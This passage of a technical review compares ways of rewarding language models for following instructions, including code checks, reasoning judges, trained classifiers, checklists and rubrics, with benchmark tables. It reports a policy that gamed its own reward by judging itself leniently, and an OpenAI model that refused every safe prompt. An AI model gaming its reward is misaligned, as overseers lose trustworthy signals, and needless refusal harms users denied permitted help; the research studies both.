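| QwQ-32B for soft, hard ignored | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| QwQ-32B for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |

Replacing QwQ-32B as the judge with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, lowers the IFEval score by 7.6 points. The replacement has more than twice as many parameters, so size cannot explain the drop. Peng and colleagues suggest that judging every soft constraint in a single pass requires step-by-step reasoning, which the ordinary model does less well.

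This explanation fits the table only partly. The CFBench score falls by just one point, although a model that was bad at judging soft constraints should do the most damage there, since a model judges every CFBench constraint. Adding the ordinary judge to code alone still gains 12 points on CFBench, compared with 13 for QwQ-32B. The big loss is on IFEval, where programs can check every constraint. Judging soft constraints does seem to affect performance on hard ones, since QwQ-32B raised the IFEval score by 7.8 points even when training ignored hard constraints. The format constraints that reach the judge may account for some of this effect, but it is difficult to say more with only one training run per scorer.

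Checking constraints one at a time seems to provide only a small part of the benefit of reasoning. In *IF-CRITIC*, a paper from Tsinghua and the company Zhipu AI, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2025) prompted general models to check constraints either separately or all in one pass. They compared the verdicts with human labels on three test sets and with code on a fourth. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found. Separate checks raised Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's average F1 from 0.641 to 0.668. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scored 0.801 in one pass and 0.792 with separate checks. Checking separately therefore closed less than a quarter of the gap between the two models.

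The number of broken constraints that each judge catches makes the difference clearer. One of the human-labelled sets has 1,411 constraints, and the responses broke 406 of them. Working back from the F1 scores gives roughly these counts:

| Judge | Violations caught, one pass | Violations caught, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 68 of 406 | 95 of 406 |
| QwQ-32B | 227 of 406 | 292 of 406 |

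Even when it checks one constraint at a time, the ordinary model misses about three quarters of the violations. Splitting the check helps QwQ-32B catch more violations, but also makes it wrongly fail about 168 constraints instead of 52. The test sets include length constraints, which VerIF would check with code, so the figures may be worse than they would be for soft constraints alone. They are still strong evidence that splitting the check does not make an ordinary prompted model a good judge. They are much weaker evidence about a classifier trained on thousands of examples.

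Judging each constraint separately could still help training, even without making the judge much more accurate. Under VerIF, a mistake about one constraint can flip the whole soft score. If the soft score were an average over five constraints, the same mistake would change it by a fifth. Peng and colleagues do not report a VerIF run in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct checks each constraint separately. Such a run would show how much of the 7.6-point loss comes from the single verdict.

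### Code and judges in other systems

Other projects also divide constraints between code and a model, but they do not all use a reasoning judge. *RECAST* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset of 30,000 instructions, many with far more constraints than earlier datasets had. Rules can check nine of its 19 constraint types, and the other ten need a model. Like VerInstruct, it takes constraints from existing answers, but it then removes any that the answer does not meet. During reinforcement learning, each constraint is scored 0 or 1, and the reward is the average. According to Wen and colleagues, the soft constraints are checked by GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model.

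Guo and colleagues' experiment is close to the missing one. They started from models already fine-tuned on their data. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of FollowBench prompts with every constraint met from 57.1% to 61.8% for a Llama model and from 59.6% to 63.2% for a Qwen model. The IFEval gains were about one point or less. An ordinary judge can therefore supply a useful reward when it checks constraints separately. The policies, data and starting scores differ too much from Peng and colleagues' to compare the gains.

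The trained models met all the soft constraints in about 85% of prompts on the easiest level of their own test, but all the hard ones in only about 22%. Hard constraints may be that much harder to follow, but GPT-4o judges the soft ones on this test, and a lenient judge would produce the same pattern.

In *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese technology company Tencent have the policy do the reasoning before it responds. Python code checks wording, numbers and format, while a model answers True or False for each constraint on meaning or style. Training skips a group of responses if they all score below the worst response written without reasoning.

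Their results provide little evidence about the judge, because much else changed. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 50.6 to 62.4, but imitating a stronger model's answers had already raised it to 59.7. When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reasoned before each answer, training on mathematics problems alone raised its average from 68.3 to 72.1. Training on the constraint data alone lowered it to 64.8, and training on both raised it to 73.4.

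Qin and colleagues also found that prompting three ordinary models to reason before responding lowered their average scores by 4 to 12 points. They attribute the drop to shallow reasoning that only paraphrases the instruction. A judge could fail in the same way, by repeating that the poem must suit a six-year-old and then approving it. If so, the case for reasoning applies mainly to models trained to reason, and a prompt that asks for a justification may not be enough.

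Systems from 2026 still divide constraints between code and a model, but in different ways. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, a large Qwen model writes a Python function for each hard constraint. A teacher model judges conditions that no program can check, such as whether a response respects a preference from several turns earlier. *STAIF* (2026) uses verifiable rewards for hard constraints and handles soft ones in a separate stage of preference training.

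*ScopeIF* (2026) addresses constraints that require both reading and counting. If a user asks for ten titles of eight words each, a checker must find the titles before it can count their words. Responses mark titles in so many ways that a function written in advance can easily miss them. The judge in *ScopeIF* therefore writes and runs its own tool for each response, then bases its verdict on the results. This weakens the case for leaving counting to code alone, as VerIF does.

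### Smaller judges that still reason

QwQ-32B generates long outputs, and waiting for them takes up most of each training step. Peng and colleagues therefore trained a smaller judge, IF-Verifier-7B. They collected about 130,000 complex instructions, some built like those in VerInstruct and others taken from public collections of chats and instructions, each with a response from one of six models. They used QwQ-32B to generate a step-by-step check of every response, then trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to reproduce these checks.

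| Judge for soft constraints | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | SysBench | FollowBench | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 77.1 | 49.0 | 42.7 | 62.0 | 72.0 |
| IF-Verifier-7B | 80.0 | 52.7 | 49.5 | 68.8 | 70.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 84.5 | 54.0 | 54.7 | 68.6 | 72.0 |

The first row shows that reasoning alone does not make a good judge. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B also reasons before it answers, yet the policy trained with it did about as well on IFEval as the one trained with the ordinary 72-billion-parameter judge, and did not improve on the untrained policy's FollowBench score of 62.0. Training on QwQ-32B's checks closes the gap with QwQ-32B entirely on FollowBench, by more than half on SysBench and by about two fifths on IFEval. Peng and colleagues call the result comparable to QwQ-32B, which is fair for FollowBench but generous for IFEval, where it still trails by 4.5 points.

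Wen and colleagues went further with IF-CRITIC, a judge with 14 billion parameters. It reads a checklist of all the constraints in one pass and writes a short explanation and a 0 or 1 for each. To create the training data, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, wrote five critiques of every response. Two other models then checked the explanations and removed 11.3% of the data. For length constraints, a model picked out the relevant passages, Python measured them, and DeepSeek-R1 corrected its critique. A majority vote settled each verdict, and constraints with less than 75% agreement were removed. Wen and colleagues checked 353 of the final verdicts by hand and found that 96% were correct.

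The trained judge averaged an F1 of 0.866, compared with 0.801 for QwQ-32B and 0.857 for Gemini-3-Pro in its better setting. Training with it also produced better policies. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after GRPO with three reward models and no separate code checks. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a general reward model that gives each response a single score.

| Source of reward | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench | SysBench |
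|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 51.4 | 46 | 35.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 51.9 | 50 | 44.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 52.6 | 54 | 59.3 |
| IF-CRITIC | 58.8 | 59 | 66.8 |

QwQ-32B helps least on Multi-IF, as expected, because all the constraints there are hard and the judge has to count without code. IF-CRITIC's advantage there probably comes partly from the length measurements in its training data. Leaving them out lowered its F1 from 0.895 to 0.825.

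Wen and colleagues also trained a version that writes a separate critique for each constraint. Its average F1 was about 0.03 lower, so reading the constraints together seems to help slightly, even for a trained judge of this size. They did not train a version that gives verdicts without explanations, which would be the closest to Ren and colleagues' classifier. Without that version, we can't tell how much of IF-CRITIC's accuracy comes from writing the explanation and how much from the carefully filtered data.

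### Dependence on a stronger model

Smaller judges answer much of the objection about compute. IF-CRITIC needs about a third of the time per training step that QwQ-32B does, though it still has to write text for every response. Ren and colleagues' other objection, that relying on a stronger judge limits how far the policy can improve, is harder to assess. In Peng and colleagues' results, the trained TULU policy scores 84.5 on IFEval, above the 82.8 that its judge, QwQ-32B, scores when it answers the same prompts, but code supplied the rewards for most of the skills that IFEval tests. The policy still trails its judge on CFBench (72 to 80) and FollowBench (68.6 to 73.5), where soft constraints matter most. Those gaps don't show that the judge limits the policy, since the policy also started far behind.

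A distilled judge still depends on a stronger model, though only to write its training data. That model's accuracy need not limit the judge's. IF-CRITIC scores 0.866, while DeepSeek-R1, which wrote its training critiques, scores 0.815 on the same tests. Voting and filtering evidently removed many of DeepSeek-R1's mistakes.

Human labels can replace the stronger model. In *AdvancedIF*, a paper from Meta, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to check responses against a rubric. Human experts had marked every criterion in each rubric as met or not and written down why. For example, an expert might mark a criterion as not met because the headers are bold but not italic. The model first learned to imitate these assessments on about 5,000 prompts. On about 14,000 more, it then wrote its own justifications and received a reward for each verdict that matched the expert's.

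The judge's F1 against human labels rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after the first stage and to 0.728 after the second, about level with OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini (0.723). With this judge, Llama 4 Maverick improved from 51.4 to 58.1 on the AdvancedIF benchmark. The judge and the policy both started from Maverick, so no stronger model supplied the verdicts. Maverick is far larger than the other models in this comparison.

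This is the best reply to the objection about dependence, but the labels are expensive because experts had to assess responses to roughly 19,000 prompts, criterion by criterion. Ren and colleagues' pseudo-labels avoid this kind of work.

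## The case for checklists graded by a prompted language model

A third approach also checks requirements one at a time, but it prompts a general language model instead of training a classifier. The model gets a response and one narrow question, such as whether a poem is playful, and its answer is used in the reward. This approach needs neither pseudo-labels nor thousands of expert labels, and the questions can be changed without retraining anything.

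### Simple propositions in OpenAI's safety training

OpenAI used this approach to control how its models refuse dangerous requests. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes two problems OpenAI had with human feedback. Some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not help users elsewhere. Later, the model refused every safe prompt in the evaluation set, because the training data had too few needless refusals with low ratings.

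Mu and colleagues break good behaviour down into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements such as "Response contains a short apology." A language model judges whether each proposition is true of a response. Its prompt allows only "yes" or "no" as an answer, and the method uses the probabilities the model assigns to the two words. Like a classifier head, the grader therefore produces a probability without any written reasoning. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 responses by hand and adjusted the prompts until the grader's answers matched the labels well, without training the grader for this task.

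For a request the model should refuse, an ideal response apologizes briefly, declines and does not lecture the user. Multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions gives a score for "ideal", and similar products give scores for four worse classes. The reward is then

total reward = R_rm + w_1 φ_1 + … + w_N φ_N

where R_rm is the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is the probability of a proposition or class, and each w is a weight. To find the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four responses of known rank for each prompt, for example a perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one with the forbidden content. They then minimized

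loss = max(0, 1 + R_worse − R_better)

which is zero once the better response leads by at least one point. With only about 20 weights for each type of request, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

Members of the team compared the models without knowing which was which. The model trained with rule-based rewards avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of cases and answered 97.0% of the safe requests. A model trained on human safety ratings avoided unsafe content in every case but answered only 84.7% of the safe requests. However, a model trained only for helpfulness scored 93.6% and 98.1%, so there was little room to improve. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used the method since it launched GPT-4.

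Mu and colleagues expect subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay, to be harder because explicit rules for them are difficult to define. Their propositions are also fixed in advance, like Sparrow's rules, whereas a user's constraints change with every prompt.

### A new checklist for each prompt

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (July 2025) proposed having a language model write the questions too. They call the method Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF). They took 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and had four small Qwen models respond to each one. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the ways a response could fail and gave each question an importance weight from 0 to 100. If one of the small models wrote about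 a sleeping cat, the checklist for the cat poem might include "Is the cat curious?" Every checklist also includes one universal requirement, added to discourage reward hacking.

The same 72-billion-parameter model grades the responses. It scores each question from 0 to 100, and RLCF averages 25 such scores, which takes considerable compute. If the model is confident that a program can check the requirement exactly, it also writes that program. RLCF then averages the program's result, either 0 or 100, with the model's score. Suppose the model gives the cat draft 90 for "no commas" even though the draft contains a comma, and the program gives 0. The item then scores 45, whereas VerIF would give 0 because it uses only code for such constraints. The response's total is the average of its item scores, weighted by importance.

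RLCF uses these totals only to choose between two responses that the policy generates for each instruction before training starts. The response with the higher total becomes the preferred one. Viswanathan and colleagues keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one checklist item and train the policy on them with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the original model as the reference. It needs no scorer during training, so RLCF is a less demanding test of a judge than GRPO because the judge never scores a policy that has already adapted to its scoring.

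To test whether the checklist helped, Viswanathan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on preferences from the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist. They kept the 25 samples and almost the same prompt. They also tried two specialized reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. InFoBench, one of their benchmarks, has 500 instructions and measures the share of requirements met. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a model's answers to general requests beat those of a reference model.

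| Source of preferences | InFoBench | IFEval, loose, whole prompts | FollowBench, whole prompts | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 78.1 | 75.0 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| 72B judge, no checklist | 76.1 | 73.0 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| 72B judge, checklist (RLCF) | 84.1 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 73.8 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Skywork | 82.0 | 75.8 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |

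Without a checklist, the judge's preferences made the policy worse on all five benchmarks. With one, they made it better on all five, and the difference on InFoBench is eight points. The IFEval gain is less secure, since it shrinks to 0.1 points under strict scoring. (Ren and colleagues' FollowBench score for the same untrained model is much lower, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.)

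Besides splitting the question, the checklist adds the program checks, the universal requirement and the failures found in the sample responses. Viswanathan and colleagues tested the effect of the sample failures by writing checklists from the instruction alone. The policy trained with these simpler checklists scored 84.3 on InFoBench, so the sample failures cannot explain the gain there. They did matter on the other two constraint benchmarks, where the simpler checklists gave 72.8 on FollowBench and 74.3 on IFEval. The IFEval score was slightly below the untrained policy's. Leaving out the programs lowered the FollowBench score from 75.3 to 73.8, still above the untrained policy's 71.4. Splitting the question probably accounts for much of the InFoBench gain, although no run isolates it completely.

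The judge's success is surprising, because in Wen and colleagues' tests this same Qwen model missed most violations even when it checked constraints one at a time. It may have succeeded here because DPO only needs the judge to rank two responses. A lenient judge might give 85 to a poem that breaks a constraint and 95 to one that keeps it. It would answer yes for both if asked for a verdict, but its scores would still rank them correctly. Viswanathan and colleagues did not run a version with yes-or-no verdicts, which would have tested this explanation.

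The RLCF paper's title is too strong for general requests. Training with Skywork beats RLCF by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, or 4.4 after correcting for length, and is slightly ahead on Arena-Hard. Skywork also predicts human preferences better on RewardBench, a test of reward models, scoring 89.9% against 80.7% on difficult chats. But training with Skywork lowered the policy's FollowBench score, while RLCF raised it. Checklists seem better for teaching a policy to meet stated requirements, while a good reward model seems better for improving qualities that aren't on the checklist.

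### Separate verdicts or one overall rating

Viswanathan and colleagues compared a judge that checks each item with a judge that has no checklist. They did not test a judge that is given the whole checklist and asked for one score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the same month, compared scoring each item with giving one score for the whole checklist, though for questions in medicine and science.

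For each question, OpenAI's o3-mini or GPT-4o read a reference answer and wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, each marked as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Gunjal and colleagues then tested two ways to turn a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, a judge gives a 0 or 1 on each criterion separately, and the reward is

reward = (w_1 v_1 + … + w_k v_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k)

where v is the verdict and w is the weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoided pitfalls 0.8. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10, which they rescale to lie between 0 and 1.

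Every run trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. HealthBench-1k is a set of 1,000 medical prompts, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Reward | HealthBench-1k | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 0.082 | 0.303 |
| One rating, no rubric | 0.249 | 0.341 |
| Explicit, o3-mini rubrics | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Explicit, GPT-4o rubrics | 0.298 | 0.303 |
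| Implicit, o3-mini rubrics | 0.311 | 0.386 |
| Implicit, GPT-4o rubrics | 0.319 | 0.366 |
| One rating, with the reference answer | 0.316 | 0.378 |

Implicit aggregation scores higher than explicit aggregation in all four comparisons, by 0.055 and 0.022 on HealthBench-1k and by 0.053 and 0.063 on GPQA-Diamond. The GPQA figures are noisy, and with o3-mini rubrics the gap is about as large as the standard deviation across four repeated evaluations. The HealthBench result is more informative because that benchmark itself scores answers criterion by criterion, which should have favoured explicit aggregation. With o3-mini rubrics, explicit aggregation barely improves on a judge with no rubric. In this experiment, the judge benefited from having the list but not from checking its items separately.

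One of Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics shows why an overall rating might be better. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis over the first four hours, and the rubric has seven criteria. A response that recommends twice the safe dose but meets the other six criteria loses 1.0 of 5.2 points, for a reward of 0.81. A response with the right dose but no calculation could fail three overlapping criteria, on the formula, the worked steps and the patient's data, for a reward of 0.54. The weighted sum therefore ranks the dangerous answer higher. A higher weight for the dose would fix this example, but rubric writers would have to anticipate every such case in every rubric. A judge that sees the whole list can recognize that three criteria concern the same omission, or that one mistake makes the rest of the answer worthless. It can also penalize a fault that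 no criterion mentions.

Clumsy wording may explain some of explicit aggregation's disadvantage. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls so that a good response satisfies them. But the pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric begins "Does not mention the risks", so a literal judge would reward a response for leaving the risks out. A judge that rates the whole response can infer the intended meaning. About 13% of the criteria in the medical data are pitfalls, though it is unclear how many have this problem.

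Later results also favour an overall rating. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training with one overall score gave 47.6 at 8 billion parameters and training with weighted criteria gave 29.5, both averaged over three runs. *Judging the Judges* (2026) keeps the single rating but combines two judges, giving more weight to the more confident one. Other researchers keep separate verdicts and change how they combine them, including in Shahriari, Som and Song's *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026).

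The argument is weaker for the constraints in a user's instruction. A medical rubric is another model's list of what a good answer should contain, so its criteria often overlap and some matter far more than others. A user who asks for a playful poem with no commas has stated both requirements, and neither makes the other redundant. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that separate verdicts are more transparent and easier to control. That helps researchers find mistakes, but GRPO still reduces the verdicts to one number per response.

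### How capable the judge has to be

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, compared separate verdicts with overall verdicts on ordinary constraints. They used GRPO to train Command R7B, a Cohere model with about 7 billion parameters, on 56,339 prompts containing the same 25 types of constraint as IFEval. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a checklist for each prompt, usually with five to eight items. In the main experiments, a separate open model, GPT-OSS-20B or GPT-OSS-120B, answered yes or no for each item, and the reward was the share of items passed. Dash and colleagues call this version Soft-RLVR and use the name Soft-SVeRL only for a version in which the model being trained checks its own responses.

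Command R7B scored 73.9% on IFEval before training. The table shows its scores after training with checklists and with a single yes or no for the whole response.

| Verifier | Share of checklist items passed | One verdict on the response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.2 | 80.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.0 | 85.6 |

Training with IFEval's own rules as the reward reached 88.9%, so the prompted verifiers achieved about two thirds to three quarters of the possible gain without code. Splitting the check helped the smaller verifier by 3.4 points and made almost no difference to the larger one.

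Dash and colleagues predicted this pattern from the way errors average out. A single yes-or-no verdict can have a variance of up to 0.25. If K verdicts err independently, their average has a variance of at most 1/(4K), or 0.05 for five constraints. But averaging distorts the target, because it gives partial credit to responses that break a constraint. Grading each constraint separately is worthwhile if the noise it removes matters more than this distortion, which is more likely when the verifier is unreliable. The benefit is smaller if the errors are not independent, and they may not be, since a verifier that misreads a poem could get both its tone and its audience wrong.

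Dash and colleagues did not train these general models to act as verifiers, but let them reason for up to 32,000 tokens before each answer. Their success shows that a judge can work without special training, but does not show whether it would work without reasoning. Their use of reasoning makes them more like Peng and colleagues' QwQ-32B than the OpenAI grader.

Small models do much worse as verifiers. After 200 training steps, the policy scored 73.8% with the original Command R7B as the verifier, no better than before training, compared with 82.4% with GPT-OSS-20B and 84.0% with GPT-OSS-120B. Mu and colleagues also found that larger graders were more accurate. Their largest, comparable in size to GPT-4, judged propositions correctly 93.6% of the time, the next two 74.8% and 68.1%, and the smallest 43.8%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Ren and colleagues obtained gains with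 a trained 7-billion-parameter classifier, whereas Dash and colleagues got none from prompting a model of that size. The two studies used different policies and training data, but the comparison is a good reason to train a verifier if it has to be small.

Another problem with self-verification is that the policy can raise its reward by judging more leniently instead of writing better responses. In a first attempt, it learned to answer yes to almost everything, and its IFEval score fell to 55.1% by step 400. Dash and colleagues then also trained it as a verifier, using labelled examples and its own recent responses, and penalized yes votes on responses that had failed at least one item. They reduced the partial credit for incomplete responses as well. With eight votes per item, the policy reached 77.0% after 100 steps. This gain of 3.1 points is small, and although the method needs no separate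 verifier, it still requires labelled data.

The quality of the checklist matters too. With GPT-OSS-20B as the verifier, checklists written by the original policy gave 75.1% after 200 steps, DeepSeek-R1's gave 82.4%, and the true constraints gave 85.9%. Switching from the policy's checklists to DeepSeek-R1's added 7.3 points, while switching to the larger GPT-OSS verifier with DeepSeek-R1's checklists added only 1.6. Ren and colleagues avoid this source of error because they know which constraints each instruction contains.

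## What splitting the check and reasoning each add to accuracy

The classifier, VerIF and the prompted graders all raised benchmark scores, but with different policies and training data. Ren and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison because they trained the same policy, Distill-Qwen-7B, with each of five scorers, apparently on the same instructions. Four of the scorers cover every combination of a split or whole check, with or without written reasoning. Each table cell shows the trained policy's scores on IFEval, CFBench and FollowBench, in that order.

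| | No written reasoning | Reasoning before the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **A verdict on each constraint** | 7B classifier: 71.7 / 42.0 / 49.1 | QwQ-32B: 72.5 / 46.0 / 51.1 |
| **One result for the response** | 7B Bradley-Terry model: 65.6 / 40.0 / 39.4 | QwQ-32B: 69.9 / 45.0 / 45.8 |

The untrained policy scored 61.7, 36.0 and 41.7. Subtracting one cell from another gives the effect of each change.

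| Change of scorer | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the check, with QwQ-32B | +2.6 | +1.0 | +5.3 |
| Splitting the check, from Bradley-Terry to classifier | +6.1 | +2.0 | +9.7 |
| QwQ-32B for the classifier, split check | +0.8 | +4.0 | +2.0 |
| QwQ-32B for Bradley-Terry, whole check | +4.3 | +5.0 | +6.4 |

The two QwQ-32B runs give the best estimate of the effect of splitting the check, because both use the same judge. Splitting improved scores on all three benchmarks, but only the FollowBench gain is clearly larger than the noise from the choice of prompts. An IFEval score near 70% has a standard error of about two points. Each score also comes from a single training run, so repeating the training could shift it further.

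The gain from the Bradley-Terry model to the classifier is about twice as large, but that step changes the training loss as well as splitting the check. The Bradley-Terry model also seems to have been a poor scorer, since the policy trained with it scored lower on FollowBench than the untrained policy. Part of the 9.7 points probably reflects that weakness.

Replacing the classifier with QwQ-32B adds 0.8 points on IFEval, which is only four prompts, and 4.0 points on CFBench. QwQ-32B is also larger and differently trained, so the gain cannot be credited to reasoning alone. The two also score differently, since QwQ-32B gives each constraint a 0 or a 1, while the classifier gives a probability. When Ren and colleagues replaced the classifier's probabilities with 0 or 1 in their August paper, the policy's scores fell to 69.9, 41.0 and 47.1, which are 2.6, 5.0 and 4.0 points below those with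 QwQ-32B. The classifier's finer output therefore hides some of the difference in judgment between the two scorers.

When QwQ-32B and the classifier from Ren and colleagues both check each constraint, QwQ-32B trains the better policy on all three benchmarks. Ren and colleagues write in their appendix that QwQ-32B trains a worse policy than their classifier, but this is true only of the whole-response version on IFEval and FollowBench.

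The fifth scorer was IF-Verifier-7B, the smaller reasoning judge from the VerIF project. With it, the policy scored 69.1, 41.0 and 41.6. These scores are 3.5, 1.0 and 2.2 points higher than with the Bradley-Terry model, and 2.6, 1.0 and 7.5 points lower than with the classifier. All three scorers have 7 billion parameters. If IF-Verifier-7B gave one verdict on the whole response, as it does in VerIF, then splitting without reasoning did better at this size than reasoning without splitting. The comparison doesn't include a 7-billion-parameter judge that does both.

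### Agreement with human rankings

Splitting the check also makes the reward less sparse, which could improve the policy even if the scorer is no more accurate, so Ren and colleagues measured accuracy separately. They used 50 instructions with four constraints and 50 with five. Each instruction had a set of responses that met anywhere from one constraint to all of them. They compared each scorer's ranking of the responses with a human ranking. The table gives Kendall's tau, multiplied by 100.

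| Scorer | Four constraints | Five constraints |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, each constraint | 78.0 | 74.8 |
| QwQ-32B, whole response | 76.7 | 73.2 |
| 7B classifier | 62.7 | 61.2 |
| IF-Verifier-7B | 58.7 | 61.2 |
| 7B Bradley-Terry model | 59.3 | 48.8 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 74.8 means the scorer puts about 87% of pairs in the right order, and a tau of 61.2 means about 81%. With only fifty groups, the average tau has a standard error of roughly four points if tau varies by about 30 points from group to group. QwQ-32B's lead over the classifier is well outside that range, but the classifier's lead over IF-Verifier-7B and the difference between the two versions of QwQ-32B are not.

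The classifier may also have had an unfair advantage. The 50 groups that Ren and colleagues used to check their pseudo-labels came from the classifier's training data. The five-constraint groups in this comparison match those in size and number and may well be the same groups. If so, the classifier had already been trained on these responses three times, with labels that follow the order it was supposed to reproduce. QwQ-32B's true lead would then be larger than the table shows.

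Taken at face value, these figures suggest that splitting the check hardly changed QwQ-32B's accuracy. Its tau rose by less than two points, while the policy's FollowBench score rose by 5.3. Wen and colleagues also found that separate checks left QwQ-32B's average F1 almost unchanged. If so, most of the training gain would come from the less sparse reward. The comparison between the classifier and IF-Verifier-7B is also consistent with this, since they have the same tau on five constraints but the policies trained with them are 7.5 points apart on FollowBench.

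### A judge whose description changed

The two versions of the paper seem to describe QwQ-32B's whole-response score differently. In August 2025, Ren and colleagues reported a tau of 73.2 for QwQ-32B on five-constraint groups, using a judge that assesses whether a response satisfies "the given constraint" and assigns a 1 or a 0. That sounds like a separate check of each constraint. The later version reports the same 73.2 for a judge that outputs 1 only if the response meets every constraint, and gives a new figure, 74.8, for the separate check.

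A short calculation shows why the description matters. An all-or-nothing judge gives many responses the same score, and the usual form of Kendall's tau for data with ties is

tau-b = (C − D) / √((N − T_h)(N − T_j))

where N is the number of pairs, C and D are the numbers of pairs that the two rankings put in the same and in opposite orders, and T_h and T_j are the numbers of pairs tied in the human ranking and in the judge's. Five responses make ten pairs. If they meet one, two, three, four and five constraints, a judge that makes no mistakes gives them 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. It orders four pairs correctly and leaves six tied, so tau-b is 4/√(10 × 4), or about 0.63. With four responses the limit for a faultless judge is 3/√(6 × 3), or 0.71. The reported values, 0.732 and 0.767, are both higher.

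An all-or-nothing judge can score higher by being too lenient than by making no mistakes. If it also passes the response that meets four of the five constraints, it orders six pairs correctly and leaves four tied, which gives a tau-b of 0.77. Such a judge could therefore average 0.732, but only by passing near misses in most groups. A different treatment of ties, such as ranking tied responses in list order, could also raise the figure. The simplest explanation is that the August description was right and both rows describe separate checks. The two rows' running times also fit that explanation, since they differ by only 4% with five constraints and 10% with four.

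The policy scores may still be sound. The August paper has no policy trained with QwQ-32B, so those results are new in the later version, whose appendix states that the whole-response reward followed VerIF. But if 73.2 and 74.8 both come from separate checks, the comparison doesn't measure QwQ-32B's accuracy with a single verdict. The inference that splitting the check hardly affects its accuracy would then rest mainly on Wen and colleagues' tests.

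### The same base model at 71.7 and 79.5

Peng and colleagues also trained Distill-Qwen-7B with VerIF, and it scored 79.5 on IFEval with loose scoring, compared with 71.7 when trained with Ren and colleagues' classifier. Ren and colleagues included both scores in one table in the August version of their paper, where they marked VerIF's as copied from the VerIF paper. The later version omits the VerIF row.

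Part of the gap existed before training, because the untrained model scored 65.1 in one paper and 61.7 in the other. VerIF still has the larger gain, 14.4 points compared with 10.0. But when Ren and colleagues imitated VerIF by having QwQ-32B judge whole responses, they gained only 8.2 points. Nearly the same kind of reward therefore produced gains 6.2 points apart in two laboratories.

The training setups differ in several ways that could explain the 6.2-point difference. Peng and colleagues sampled more responses per instruction, used instructions with more constraints and chose their best checkpoint by its IFEval score. Nobody has tested which of these matters most. The difference is larger than QwQ-32B's lead over the classifier on any of the three benchmarks, so a higher score in one paper doesn't show that its method is better.

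Ren and colleagues claim that their models consistently outperform VerIF with the same base architecture, but their table does not support this. In it, an 8-billion-parameter VerIF policy beats their Llama policy on four of the eight benchmarks, including IFEval (87.1 to 83.0) and CFBench (41.0 to 40.0). Their Llama policy leads by a wide margin on Collie, 50.2 to 28.3, but it scored 46.5 there before any training. The two policies also started from different checkpoints, with VerIF starting from TULU 3 SFT.

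### What code and judges get right

Peng and colleagues compared checkers directly on IFBench before they trained anything. In this test, each instruction comes with two responses, and the checker has to pick the one that follows the instruction better. The table shows how often each checker picked correctly for each kind of constraint the worse response broke.

| Checker | Worse response breaks only hard constraints | Worse response breaks only soft constraints |
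|---|---|---|
| Code | 60.6% | 13.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 31.5% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 19.7% | 45.3% |
| Code for hard constraints, QwQ-32B for soft | 61.3% | 48.1% |

Random guessing would be correct half the time, so ties, such as when a judge passes both responses, probably count as failures. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing checkers but do not show how often a single verdict is right.

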